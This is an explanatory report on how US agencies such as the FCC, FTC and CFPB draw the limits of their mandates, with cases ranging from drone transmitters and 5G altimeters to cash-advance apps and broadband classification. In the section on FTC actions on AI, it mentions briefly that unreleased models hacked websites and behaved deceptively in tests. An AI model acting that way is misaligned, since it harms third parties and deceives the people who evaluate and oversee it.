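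The FCC still reviewed the risk of orbital debris, because it has long reasoned that debris endangers satellites and therefore affects the use of radio. No similar argument connects radio with a bright night sky. The legal distinction is reasonable, but the agency applied it unevenly. It counted the benefits of testing the mirror in favor of the license but treated most of the mirror's possible harms as outside its authority.

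The FCC approved Reflect Orbital's satellite without being able to consider its effects on astronomy. *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers* (Zhang 2026) reports that the company wants more than 50,000 satellites by 2035. The American Astronomical Society fears the FCC will be equally unable to consider the effects of a fleet. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has proposed to certify space activities that no other agency regulates, and it intends to consider light pollution. However, certification would be voluntary, so it might not constrain companies that don't apply.

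### HobbyKing

HobbyKing, an online hobby shop, sold transmitters that send video from a drone to its pilot. The FCC must approve such equipment before it is sold, but exempts transmitters that work only on the frequencies set aside for amateur radio, where licensed hobbyists have traditionally built their own sets. HobbyKing's transmitters could also use other frequencies, but the company sometimes marketed them as amateur radio equipment, according to *FCC Fines HobbyKing Nearly $3 Million for Marketing Unauthorized Drone Transmitters* by ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators. ARRL had complained about the products in January 2017.

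The FCC had warned HobbyKing in 2016. It found that the company went on to market 65 models without approval. Twelve could operate in bands reserved for federal uses, and three exceeded the power limits and could interfere with weather radar at airports.

HobbyKing first defended itself by saying it did not sell to the United States, although an amateur radio operator had bought two of the devices and received them at a US address. CommLawBlog's *FCC Enforces Against Drone Radios* (2018) adds that the company pointed to a notice on its website telling buyers to be aware of local laws. HobbyKing later called its products "versatile" equipment and argued that the FCC had no rule written for drone accessories that worked both on and off the amateur bands.

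In its *Forfeiture Order* (2020), the FCC said that its rules cover every device that intentionally emits radio energy unless an exemption applies, and that the amateur exemption covers only devices that use amateur frequencies alone. Otherwise, any manufacturer could escape approval by adding an amateur frequency to its product. The FCC had taken the same position in 2004 against a truck-stop company whose "amateur" radios needed only trivial internal changes to operate on Citizens Band, a set of channels popular with truckers.

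The penalty was $2,861,128. The FCC charged $12,250 for each of 50 models and the legal maximum of $147,290 for each of 15 others that it considered an egregious threat to public safety. The remaining $39,278 was for failing to answer the agency's questions fully.

The label was easy to reject because both the rule and its exemption depended on frequency. A technician can measure a transmitter's frequencies and get the same result whether the box is labeled "amateur", "drone" or "versatile". The FCC did not have to find out how buyers planned to use the equipment or prove that it had disrupted a flight. If the exemption had instead covered equipment "intended for amateurs", HobbyKing's marketing would have been evidence that its equipment was exempt.

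Enforcement was slow even though the trigger was clear. The law generally requires the FCC to warn a seller that holds no FCC license before fining it, and HobbyKing told the agency that it had stopped selling the 65 models only in July 2018. In June 2021, more than four years after the first warning, the FCC rejected the company's last request to reconsider the fine (ARRL, *FCC Reaffirms Nearly $3 Million Fine for Marketing Unauthorized Drone Transmitters*, 2021).

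### 5G and aircraft altimeters

The FCC's most serious recent boundary dispute concerned transmitters that it had clearly authorized. An aircraft's radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, and pilots depend on it when landing in fog. Altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. In early 2020 the FCC decided to auction frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz for 5G mobile service, judging the 0.22 GHz gap wide enough to protect aircraft. But some altimeters had weak filters and could pick up strong signals from well outside their band. In October 2020 RTCA, an aviation standards group, warned of a major risk of interference.

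The FAA is responsible for aviation safety but does not license cell towers. In December 2020, it and the Department of Transportation wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which represents federal agencies on spectrum matters, to ask that the auction be postponed. That office did not put the letter in the FCC's record. Bidding began a week after the letter and raised about $81 billion, more than any earlier US spectrum auction. Verizon bid about $45 billion. The carriers expected to start using the first frequencies, from 3.7 to 3.8 GHz, on December 5, 2021.

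The FAA could restrict aircraft, though it had no power to switch off towers. In November 2021 it warned that it might impose restrictions, and AT&T and Verizon postponed their 5G launch until January 5. On December 7 the FAA prohibited landings that relied on radio altimeters wherever it determined that 5G signals might interfere. Airlines predicted mass cancellations. AT&T and Verizon agreed to wait another two weeks, and the day before the new launch date they agreed to leave some towers near runways switched off. Several foreign airlines canceled flights to the United States anyway. The FAA then assessed altimeters model by model, and by the end of January it had cleared about 90 percent of the US commercial fleet for most low-visibility landings.

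The carriers argued that about 40 countries already used similar frequencies without reported harm to aircraft. The FAA replied that conditions abroad were different because some countries used lower power and France restricted transmitters near airports. The outcome does not show who was right, because the carriers limited their signals near runways and airlines fitted better equipment.

The parties settled the dispute by negotiation, without a court ruling. In June 2022 the carriers agreed to keep some limits until July 2023 while airlines installed filters or new altimeters. In 2023 they promised to keep signals lower around 188 airports until January 2028, and the FAA required airliners to have altimeters that could tolerate 5G signals by February 2024. Although the FCC had authority over the transmitters from the start, the carriers began full service near airports more than a year and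 a half late.

Because its mandate covers radio transmission, the FCC clearly had authority to license the cell towers. That did not settle whether the signals were safe for aircraft, because interference depends on the receiver as well as the transmitter. The FCC could have ordered lower power near runways, but requiring better altimeters was up to the FAA, which had no power over the towers. The two agencies had not agreed on how to combine these remedies before the government sold the frequencies.

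In August 2022 the FCC and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration updated their 2003 agreement on coordinating spectrum decisions. They will need the agreement because in 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction at least another 0.1 GHz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz, in the gap that was meant to protect the altimeters.

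## Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without naming any product or technology. Unfairness cannot be measured with an instrument, as a radio signal can, but Congress made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responsible for policing it across most of the US economy. The FTC pursued ASUS, for example, over its router passwords. It also enforces antitrust law.

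### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company deceives consumers if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead people, acting reasonably, about something that matters to their decision. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

A practice can be unfair even if the company tells the truth. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 1984 the FTC used this test to ban most wage assignments, which let a lender collect a borrower's pay from the employer without going to court. Lenders argued that the agency could not intervene unless a seller had used deceit or coercion or hidden important facts. The D.C. Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court, upheld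 the ban.

A regulator can apply both tests to Brigit, a phone app that lends small sums before payday. According to the FTC, Brigit advertised "instant" cash advances of up to $250 to people who paid $9.99 a month, and told them they could cancel anytime. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Alleges FinTech Provider Engaged in Dark Patterns, Concealed Fees* reports that, according to the FTC, only about 1 percent of customers could get $250 and about 20 percent could get nothing.

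The advertisement meets the test for deception. Someone short of money would reasonably take it to mean a fair chance of getting $250, and the prospect of that money was the reason to subscribe.

Brigit also stopped customers from canceling while they had an unpaid advance, and kept withdrawing $9.99 a month from their bank accounts. The FTC challenged the cancellation process under a separate law on online subscriptions, but these facts would probably meet the unfairness test too. The monthly loss was small, but the FTC counts a small loss to many people as substantial. Customers who had read "cancel anytime" could not have anticipated this. Brigit could have collected the advance without also charging for membership, even if it had argued that keeping borrowers enrolled helped it recover its money.

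### From competitors to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act of 1914 banned only "unfair methods of competition". In the 1920s a company called Raladam sold Marmola, obesity tablets made with dried animal thyroid, and the FTC ordered it to stop advertising them as safe. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that the tablets could be dangerous without a doctor's supervision and that the advertisements misled people. It still set the order aside, because the FTC had not shown that the advertisements hurt a competitor.

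The mandate already depended on an effect, but that effect was injury to other sellers, so it did not cover products that harmed only their buyers. The FTC eventually collected evidence about Raladam's competitors and won a second case against the company in 1942. By then, Congress had added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the ban through the Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938, so the FTC no longer had to find an injured competitor in other cases.

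In the 1970s the FTC began to treat conduct as "unfair" because it offended "public policy", as an FTC official recalled in a 2003 history. The best-known result was a 1978 proposal to ban television advertising aimed at young children. Congress blocked the proposal and in 1980 briefly let the agency's funding lapse.

In December 1980 the commissioners responded with a policy statement that made unjustified consumer injury "the primary focus of the FTC Act" and set out the three conditions for finding it. They narrowed their own mandate to keep Congress from narrowing it further. In 1994 Congress wrote the conditions into the statute and added that public policy may support a finding of unfairness but may not be the main reason for it. The test has been in force for more than thirty years, and Congress has not amended it for any new technology.

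### Exempt industries

The FTC Act has no list of covered products, but it does have a list of businesses that Section 5 does not cover. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018) exempts:

- banks, savings and loan institutions, and federal credit unions
- common carriers, such as telephone companies, when they act as carriers
- airlines
- meatpackers and others, so far as the Packers and Stockyards Act covers them

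The FTC Act also mostly excludes nonprofit organizations, and another law limits the FTC's power over insurance. Congress exempted most of these industries because other regulators already supervised them. Boundary disputes at the FTC are therefore more likely to concern the type of company than what its product contains.

### Cash advances, "tips" and "express fees"

Apps such as Brigit are a test of relabeling because many of them say they do not make loans. A customer receives perhaps $100 a few days before payday, and the app takes the money back when the pay arrives. The app may charge no interest but ask for a "tip" and charge an "express fee" of a few dollars to send the money immediately. About 10 million Americans use such products. Rogelberg (2026), in *10 million Americans are using advance loan apps to get their paychecks*, reports that more than 95 percent of advances from apps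 that deal directly with consumers carried a fee or a tip.

What a company calls its product and fees can matter under the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders disclose the cost of borrowing as an annual percentage rate. The act defines "credit" as a right to defer payment of a debt, and its duties generally apply only to businesses that impose a "finance charge" or let customers repay in more than four installments. A company can therefore try to avoid the act by arguing that its customers owe no debt or that they chose to pay the charge.

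The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that interprets this law, has changed its position repeatedly:

- In November 2020 it said that advances arranged through an employer were not credit if they were free to the worker and met several other conditions.
- In mid-2024 it proposed to treat all advances on wages as credit, and express fees and many tips as finance charges.
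- In January 2025 it rescinded the 2020 opinion, without adopting the 2024 proposal.
- In May 2025, under a new administration, it withdrew both the 2020 opinion and the rescission.
- In December 2025 it issued a new opinion, more favorable to the industry than the first.

The CFPB's latest position, set out in *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products* (2025), is that an advance on wages is not credit if it meets four conditions. Payroll records must show that the worker has already earned the money, and the company must recover it through payroll, not from the worker's bank account. The company must also give up any claim against a worker whose pay doesn't cover the advance, and must not check the worker's credit risk. The CFPB reasons that such a worker is only receiving wages early and owes no debt. This reading is plausible when all the conditions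 hold. Many apps take repayment from the customer's bank account instead, and the opinion leaves open whether their advances are credit.

The CFPB's opinion also says that even if an advance is credit, tips and express fees are normally not finance charges, because customers can decline to tip or wait for free delivery. It compares the tips to those in a restaurant, which diners know are expected but can refuse. The comparison is weaker for an app that controls the screen on which the customer has to refuse. The CFPB accepts that a tip could become a finance charge if the app makes it too hard to avoid.

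Courts have mostly gone the other way. The CFPB cites five federal rulings from 2025 that treated advances as credit, though it gives them little weight because they relied on its abandoned 2024 proposal. In one, *Moss v. Cleo AI Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025), an army staff sergeant sued a cash-advance company that wanted to send the dispute to private arbitration. Federal law bars forced arbitration over credit to service members, so the definition of credit affected whether the sergeant could sue in court. The CFPB's opinion does not bind judges, although a company that follows it in good faith gets some protection from liability.

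States are also divided. Kansas, Missouri, South Carolina and Utah have passed laws under which these products are not loans, while Colorado sued the provider EarnIn under its lending laws in September 2026 (Pizzolato, 2026, *Colorado AG takes on EWA provider EarnIn*). A House committee passed a bill to set national standards by 29 votes to 22 in mid-2026 (Williams, 2026, *House finance committee passes EWA bill, among others*).

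The FTC did not need to settle any of this, because it asked whether the apps had told customers the truth about how much they could get, when they could get it and what they would pay.

| App | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brigit | Few customers could get the advertised $250, "free" instant transfers cost 99 cents, and canceling was difficult | Settled in 2023 for $18 million |
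| Dave | Customers rarely got close to the advertised $500, and paid a poorly disclosed express fee and "tips" they had not agreed to | Sued in 2024; still in court in November 2026 |
| Cleo AI | Customers got less money than promised, and later, and found it hard to cancel | Settled in 2025 for $17 million |

The case against Dave deals with the word "tip" most directly. The FTC alleges that Dave collected hundreds of millions of dollars in tips, and that many customers did not know they were paying one or could not see how to avoid it. Dave also told customers that their tips would provide meals for hungry children. According to the complaint, it donated 10 cents for each percentage point of the tip. On a $100 advance, a 15 percent tip would have been $15, of which Dave would have donated $1.50. Calling the charge a tip might have helped Dave under lending law, but the FTC treats the word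 as part of the alleged deception.

Dave denies wrongdoing and has called the suit government overreach. It dropped tips and express fees for new customers in December 2024, a month after the FTC sued, and attributed the change to customer feedback, according to Banking Dive. It now charges $5 or 5 percent of the advance, whichever is higher. On a $50 advance repaid after a week, the $5 fee amounts to an annual rate of 521 percent, according to *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns against high-cost lending.

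If Dave states the new fee clearly, the FTC has no deception case against it, however expensive the advance is. Lending law can limit the price. As Rouzer recounts, a federal court has held in a private suit that Dave's advances are credit and that a 36 percent cap on loans to service members applies. The FTC's broad mandate let it act regardless of what the product was called, but customers would still gain from a ruling that these products are loans.

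Dave may also move part of its business beyond the FTC's reach by opening a national bank. Its application was pending in November 2026, and the bank could lend at rates above many state limits. Banks are exempt from FTC enforcement under Section 5, so banking regulators would police deception by the new bank instead. Two other high-cost lenders, Enova and OppFi, withdrew bids to buy national banks earlier that fall.

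### Refunds, staff and changing priorities

In each of these cases the FTC acted after customers had paid. In November 2024, a year after the Brigit settlement, the FTC (2024) began sending out 1,818,930 payments totaling more than $17 million, or less than one month's subscription per customer. Cleo's customers waited about a year and a half, until October 2026, for payments to begin (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026). Money Talks News' *FTC to Send Out $15.8M for Cleo AI Refund* (2026) put the number of customers at more than 2.1 million, which works out to about $7.50 each.

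The FTC has found it harder to get refunds for consumers since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered businesses run by Scott Tucker to repay about $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers about the cost of payday loans. The FTC had obtained the order under a section of the FTC Act that allows courts to issue injunctions, as it had done in other cases for decades. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this section lets a court stop a practice but not order refunds. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the power in 2021, but the Senate did not.

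The FTC can still recover money through a slower process that starts inside the agency and requires proof that the conduct was plainly dishonest. It can also sue under a more specific rule or statute. This helps explain why the cash-advance cases rely partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online subscriptions that allows both refunds and civil penalties. An app that deceived people in the same way without a subscription would be just as illegal under Section 5, but the FTC would have more trouble getting their money back.

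The agency is also small for its task. It had about 1,300 employees in 2024, fewer than in the late 1970s, and they handle mergers as well as consumer protection. It can pursue only a fraction of the deception it hears about, so deceptive companies may reasonably expect to avoid enforcement.

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance what is unfair. Averitt (2024), in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement*, notes that unfairness has long been hard to define precisely. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. The same court suggested that, to count as unfair, a practice must violate an established legal policy as well as meet the three conditions. A judge in Idaho later rejected that requirement in a case about Kochava, a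 seller of phone location data. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) examines the resulting dispute.

How an agency uses a broad mandate depends heavily on its leaders. According to the FTC official, the agency almost entirely avoided using its unfairness authority in the 1990s, though it still had that power by law. The CFPB's reversals on wage advances show that the way an agency applies a narrower definition also depends on its leaders. States can make up for some federal inaction, and PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) describes California trying to do so in consumer finance.

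### FTC actions on AI

The FTC has no AI-specific statute and has seldom needed one to open a case. In September 2024 it announced five cases as "Operation AI Comply". One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Three others were against sellers who promised that AI would help customers earn money from online stores. The FTC said one of these sellers, Ascend, had defrauded people of at least $25 million.

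Nobody had to decide whether these products were really AI. If a company's "AI" turned out to be a simple script, that would only have made its advertising more misleading. But the cases were based on the sellers' promises, so they offer little guidance on a capable model whose developer promises nothing.

The unfairness test can apply to how a company uses AI, regardless of what the company advertises. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that employees had followed, searched or accused some of them. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. Although the case was based on injury to shoppers, the remedy restricted a particular technology. An agency with an effects-defined mandate can therefore still impose technical restrictions once it has found a violation.

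The fifth case in the 2024 group tested how far the FTC could go against a general tool. Rytr sold an AI writing service with an option for generating customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing facts the user had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, but it did not identify any fake review that someone had posted. The commissioners voted 3–2 for an order barring Rytr from offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, argued that the FTC was punishing a company for making a tool that others might misuse.

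In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair and the text of Section 5 unchanged since the original decision, the FTC set the order aside. It said that the complaint had not met the legal standard for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson's objection had some merit, since the injury was largely hypothetical. Still, the statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury, and a tool that invents details for reviews has few honest uses.

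The FTC Act also lets the agency study business practices without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC used this power to order seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Because the agency named the companies individually, it did not need a legal definition of a companion chatbot, and no company could leave the study by renaming its product. To stop a harmful practice, the FTC would still have to bring a case or write a rule.

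The most ambitious use of the mandate so far is an investigation that began in the summer of 2026. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) described it as a broad look at the safety of AI systems. On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

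Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic had warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Ferguson, who had objected to restricting Rytr's review generator, was now leading an investigation of the country's most advanced models.

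The FTC could open this investigation without showing that a model had crossed a compute threshold or met a definition of AI, but winning a case would be harder. Several of the incidents involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. No consumer had bought those models, so a deception case would need misleading statements about safety, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials. An unfairness case would need actual or likely injury to consumers. People whose data was on a hacked website might qualify even if they had never used the model. Likely consumer injury would be much harder to show for a model that had behaved dangerously only inside a laboratory.

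States can bring similar cases because most of their consumer protection laws follow the FTC Act or its case law, according to *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. California filed a separate suit in November.

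## Telephone and internet service, where two regulators meet

The FCC's authority over a telephone or internet company depends on what the company offers its customers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 sorts these services into two categories. A company provides a "telecommunications service" if it carries information for the public, for a fee, between points the customer chooses and "without change in the form or content". It provides an "information service" if it offers customers a way to store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information over a telecommunications link. An ordinary telephone call is in the first category and voicemail is in the second.

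This trigger is a function, not a technology or a harm. The act applies it "regardless of the facilities used", so a telephone company should not be able to change category by replacing copper wire with glass fiber. The FCC had drawn much the same line in 1980, when computers were starting to share the telephone network. It left data-processing services mostly unregulated because that market was competitive and easy to enter.

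A company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier, a term the law first applied to railroads and other transport businesses that had to serve anyone who paid. Telephone carriers must charge reasonable prices without discriminating, connect with other networks, help police with authorized wiretaps and make their services accessible to people with disabilities. They must also pay into the universal service fund, which subsidizes telephone service in remote areas and for poor households, and internet connections for schools and libraries. Companies offering information services are exempt from most of these duties.

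Long-distance companies had another reason to care about the label, because they paid "access charges" to the local telephone companies that connected each end of a call. Channel Futures' *FCC Under Pressure on VoIP* reported that a spokeswoman for AT&T, then mainly a long-distance company, put its payments to the largest local companies at about $9 billion a year. A carrier that could move its calls into the other category would avoid charges that its competitors still had to pay.

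### Calls routed over the internet

In October 2002 AT&T asked the FCC to rule that some of its ordinary long-distance calls were exempt from access charges. Callers dialed 1 and the number on a normal telephone, paid the usual price and received the usual service. Partway along the route, AT&T converted the call into internet protocol (IP), the format computers use to exchange data in small packets, and carried it over its own internet lines. It then converted the call back and delivered it through local business lines. AT&T still paid the access charge where the call began, but not where it ended.

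The FCC refused the exemption in its order on *AT&T's Phone-to-Phone IP Telephony Services* (2004). It held that a long-distance call remains a telecommunications service, even if part of the route uses IP, when it meets three conditions:

1. The customer uses ordinary telephone equipment with no added features.
2. The call begins and ends on the public telephone network.
3. The call leaves the network in the same format in which it entered, and the use of IP gives the customer nothing extra.

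AT&T's calls met all three. They also used the local companies' equipment just as other long-distance calls did. The FCC reasoned that an exemption would lead carriers to convert calls to IP, "no matter how briefly", to avoid the charges rather than because IP worked better. Its chairman, Michael Powell, wrote that letting a carrier escape its obligations by "dropping a little IP in the network" would make the universal service system collapse almost overnight.

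The use of IP did not by itself determine how a service was classified. Two months earlier the FCC had decided that Free World Dialup, which let members talk to each other over their own internet connections, was an information service.

AT&T's claim was wrong, but the FCC had encouraged it. In 1998 the agency told Congress that calls of this kind looked like telecommunications, but put off deciding whether access charges applied. In 2001 it wrote in passing that internet telephony "is exempt" from these charges. Another company had asked for a ruling in 1999 and never got one. The FCC therefore left it to the courts to decide, case by case, whether carriers owed anything for earlier calls. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy said the agency should have ruled long before.

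### Advertisements on calling cards

AT&T had a weaker argument for its prepaid calling cards. A customer dials the company's switching center, enters a code and then dials the number they want to reach. On cards that AT&T called "enhanced", the customer first had to hear an advertisement from the store that had sold the card. AT&T argued that the advertisement was stored information, so the card was an information service. It also argued that a call between two people in the same state was really two calls, one to the switching center and one from it. If the center was in another state, AT&T said, the charges for calls within a state did not apply.

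AT&T acted without waiting for the FCC to agree. It reported in investor filings that it had avoided $160 million in universal service contributions since 1999 and $340 million in access charges since November 2002, according to the FCC (2005).

The FCC rejected both arguments in *AT&T Corp. Petition for Declaratory Ruling Regarding Enhanced Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2005). It first found that AT&T was not offering customers a capability to do anything besides make a call, because the packaging did not mention the advertisements and customers could neither choose nor skip them. The FCC contrasted this with a "talking yellow pages" service, whose callers picked the kind of business they wanted to hear about.

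The agency then found that the advertisement did not change the basic character of the service, because people bought the cards to make telephone calls and the message was incidental to the calls. It gave the advertisement no more weight than the phrase "Thank you for using AT&T" in deciding where a call began and ended.

This time the FCC ordered AT&T to correct its returns for the whole period and pay the missing universal service contributions, with any late fees. The FCC had always treated calling cards as telecommunications, so AT&T could not claim to have relied on a confusing statement, as it had with IP calls. AT&T owed the access charges to local telephone companies, which had to pursue the money themselves because the FCC does not collect it.

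In his *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* on the decision, Powell accused calling-card companies of "misdirection or word games." That describes the first card well, because its advertisement gave AT&T little more than a reason to use a different label. But AT&T had already redesigned the card by then, and in November 2004 it had asked the FCC to rule on two more versions. One gave callers a menu before they dialed, with options such as hearing about a store's special offers or adding minutes. The other carried calls partly over IP.

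The menu made the card harder to classify because callers could use it to retrieve information. The FCC asked for public comment on both versions and in 2006 classified them as telecommunications services too.

Both disputes arose because carriers paid different amounts for similar uses of the same network. Michael Copps, another commissioner, called the system "an open invitation for abuse" in 2004. The FCC later reduced the incentive to relabel services. In 2006 it made internet telephone companies such as Vonage pay into the universal service fund, without deciding which category they belonged to. In 2011 it began phasing out most charges for completing a call. These changes were more durable than another ruling on one company's product would have been, because a carrier has little reason to change its label if doing so saves no money.

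### Broadband

The FCC's tests worked for calling cards because people buy them to make calls, not to hear advertisements. Broadband is harder to classify. An internet provider carries data between a customer and the websites the customer chooses, which sounds like telecommunications. But it usually also runs a directory that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers need, and it may offer email or storage, all of which sound like an information service.

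In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable television lines as an information service. Brand X, a small internet provider, challenged the decision. If the cable companies were common carriers, they might have had to let competitors like Brand X use their lines. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC by six votes to three in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005).

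The justices disagreed about what it means to "offer" something. Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, argued that people would not normally say a car dealer offers engines, although every car it offers contains one. A cable company could likewise offer internet access without separately offering the transmission inside it. Antonin Scalia answered in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to your door does offer delivery. The majority found the word ambiguous and, under the *Chevron* rule then in force, accepted the FCC's reading.

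The label became more important when the FCC tried to impose net neutrality rules, which bar internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or favoring those that pay. In 2010 the agency adopted such rules but left broadband in the information category. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the main ones because they treated internet providers as common carriers, even though the FCC had not classified them that way. The FCC responded by reclassifying broadband.

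| FCC decision | Category for broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019, but not a ban on state rules |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

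Congress did not change the two definitions during this period. The 2015 decision could reasonably be defended, because by then many customers got their email and storage from companies such as Google and wanted little from an internet provider except a connection. But no comparable change in the product preceded the reversals of 2017 and 2024, each of which followed a change of president.

Regulators, like firms, can therefore relabel a product. The FCC used a label to gain a power that a court had said it lacked, whereas AT&T had used one to shed duties. In 2024 the FCC also chose not to apply most of the usual common-carrier requirements to broadband, including price regulation. It needed the telecommunications label mainly to impose the few duties it wanted.

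The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped the alternation with *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). After *Loper Bright*, it no longer had to defer to the FCC, and the judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". They rejected the agency's view that a broadband provider is merely a "dumb pipe" for other people's data, and held that providers offer only an information service because they give customers the ability to obtain, store and use information. They reached a similar conclusion about mobile broadband.

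The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. In August the public interest groups that had defended the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court (Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*, 2025). The FCC now has no general direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress gives it one, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). State net neutrality laws remain in effect (Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*).

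The ruling gave internet providers stability after three reversals in nine years, but the FCC now cannot easily respond if broadband changes again. Privacy advocates also lost a possible regulator of these providers. In *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the 2024 decision would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent.

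### "Unlimited" data

The FCC's choice of label also affects what the FTC may do, because the FTC's mandate exempts common carriers. When the FCC called broadband a telecommunications service in 2015, the FTC lost its authority over broadband service, though Congress had not amended the FTC Act. It regained that authority in 2018, when the FCC's reversal took effect.

AT&T argued for a much wider exemption in a case about mobile data. When its mobile division was the only US carrier for the iPhone, it sold customers "unlimited" data for a flat monthly fee. It stopped selling the plan to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing ones keep it. In 2011 it began slowing their connections once they had used a certain amount of data in a month, whether or not the network was busy. The FTC said the limit was as low as 2 gigabytes and the slower speeds made browsing the web or watching video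 nearly impossible. It sued in October 2014, alleging AT&T had not properly told customers about the practice.

Mobile data was not a common-carrier service at the time. AT&T responded that it also sold mobile voice calls, which were a common-carrier service. According to Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, AT&T was arguing that a company that was a common carrier in any line of business was exempt from the FTC in all of them.

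A trial judge rejected AT&T's argument, but in August 2016 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted it. They held that the exemption depended on the company's status, not on what it was doing. They relied partly on the FTC Act's exemption for meatpackers, which applies only "insofar as" another law covers them. Congress had not put those words in the exemption for common carriers.

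### Buying an exemption

Suppose an online retailer that misleads its customers buys a telephone company and merges it into its own business. If the exemption depends on status, the retailer is now a common carrier and the FTC can no longer sue it over its online store. The FCC cannot take over the case, because communications law treats a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. This may leave no federal consumer protection agency able to police the online store.

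The FTC raised this danger when it asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, writing that companies could become common carriers "by offering new services or through corporate acquisitions" (quoted in Riese, *The FTC wants to reverse a ruling that hobbled its authority*). It named Comcast, Google and ExxonMobil, whose oil pipelines are common carriers, as companies that already sold both common-carrier and other services.

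The 2016 judges had anticipated part of the problem, noting that AT&T did not owe its status to buying "some minor division" that brought in a tiny fraction of its revenue. The law firm Constantine Cannon therefore thought a large company could "probably not" protect itself by acquiring a small cable business. Another firm, Cooley, pointed out that the judges had described AT&T as a carrier for "a substantial part of its activity".

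That caveat would have stopped the cheapest purchases, but it didn't specify how much regulated business a company needed to escape FTC jurisdiction. A company with much to fear from the agency could still have bought a larger carrier. Entity-based regulation creates the opposite incentive, to avoid becoming the regulated kind of company.

An exemption based on status can work for banks because banking regulators supervise the whole bank and can act against deception in any part of it. The FCC's common-carrier authority covers only common-carrier services, so exempting an entire carrier from the FTC's authority leaves some activities that neither agency can regulate.

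### The 2018 reversal and the settlement

The FCC supported the FTC in court, although AT&T's argument would have left the FCC as the company's only federal communications regulator. Kelley Drye's *Support for FTC Jurisdiction Over Broadband* connects that support to the FCC's broadband plans, which by then depended on the result. In December 2017 the FCC voted to return broadband to the information category and leave consumer protection to the FTC. Under the 2016 ruling, the FTC could not have taken on that role for any broadband provider that was also a substantial telephone carrier.

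In February 2018 a larger panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges unanimously ruled for the FTC. Judge McKeown's opinion in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (2018) held that a common carrier is exempt only while it acts as one. Congress had created the exemption in 1914 because another agency already regulated railroads and telephone companies as carriers. Even then, some carriers also ran businesses such as amusement parks, which courts did not treat as common carriage. The congressman who managed the House bill had said that a railroad's non-carrier work should come under the FTC.

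The judges gave little weight to the wording about meatpackers, which Congress had added more than forty years after it wrote the exemption for carriers. They also rejected AT&T's argument that the FCC's 2015 decision had ended the FTC's case. AT&T had slowed its customers' data before that decision, which applied only to later conduct.

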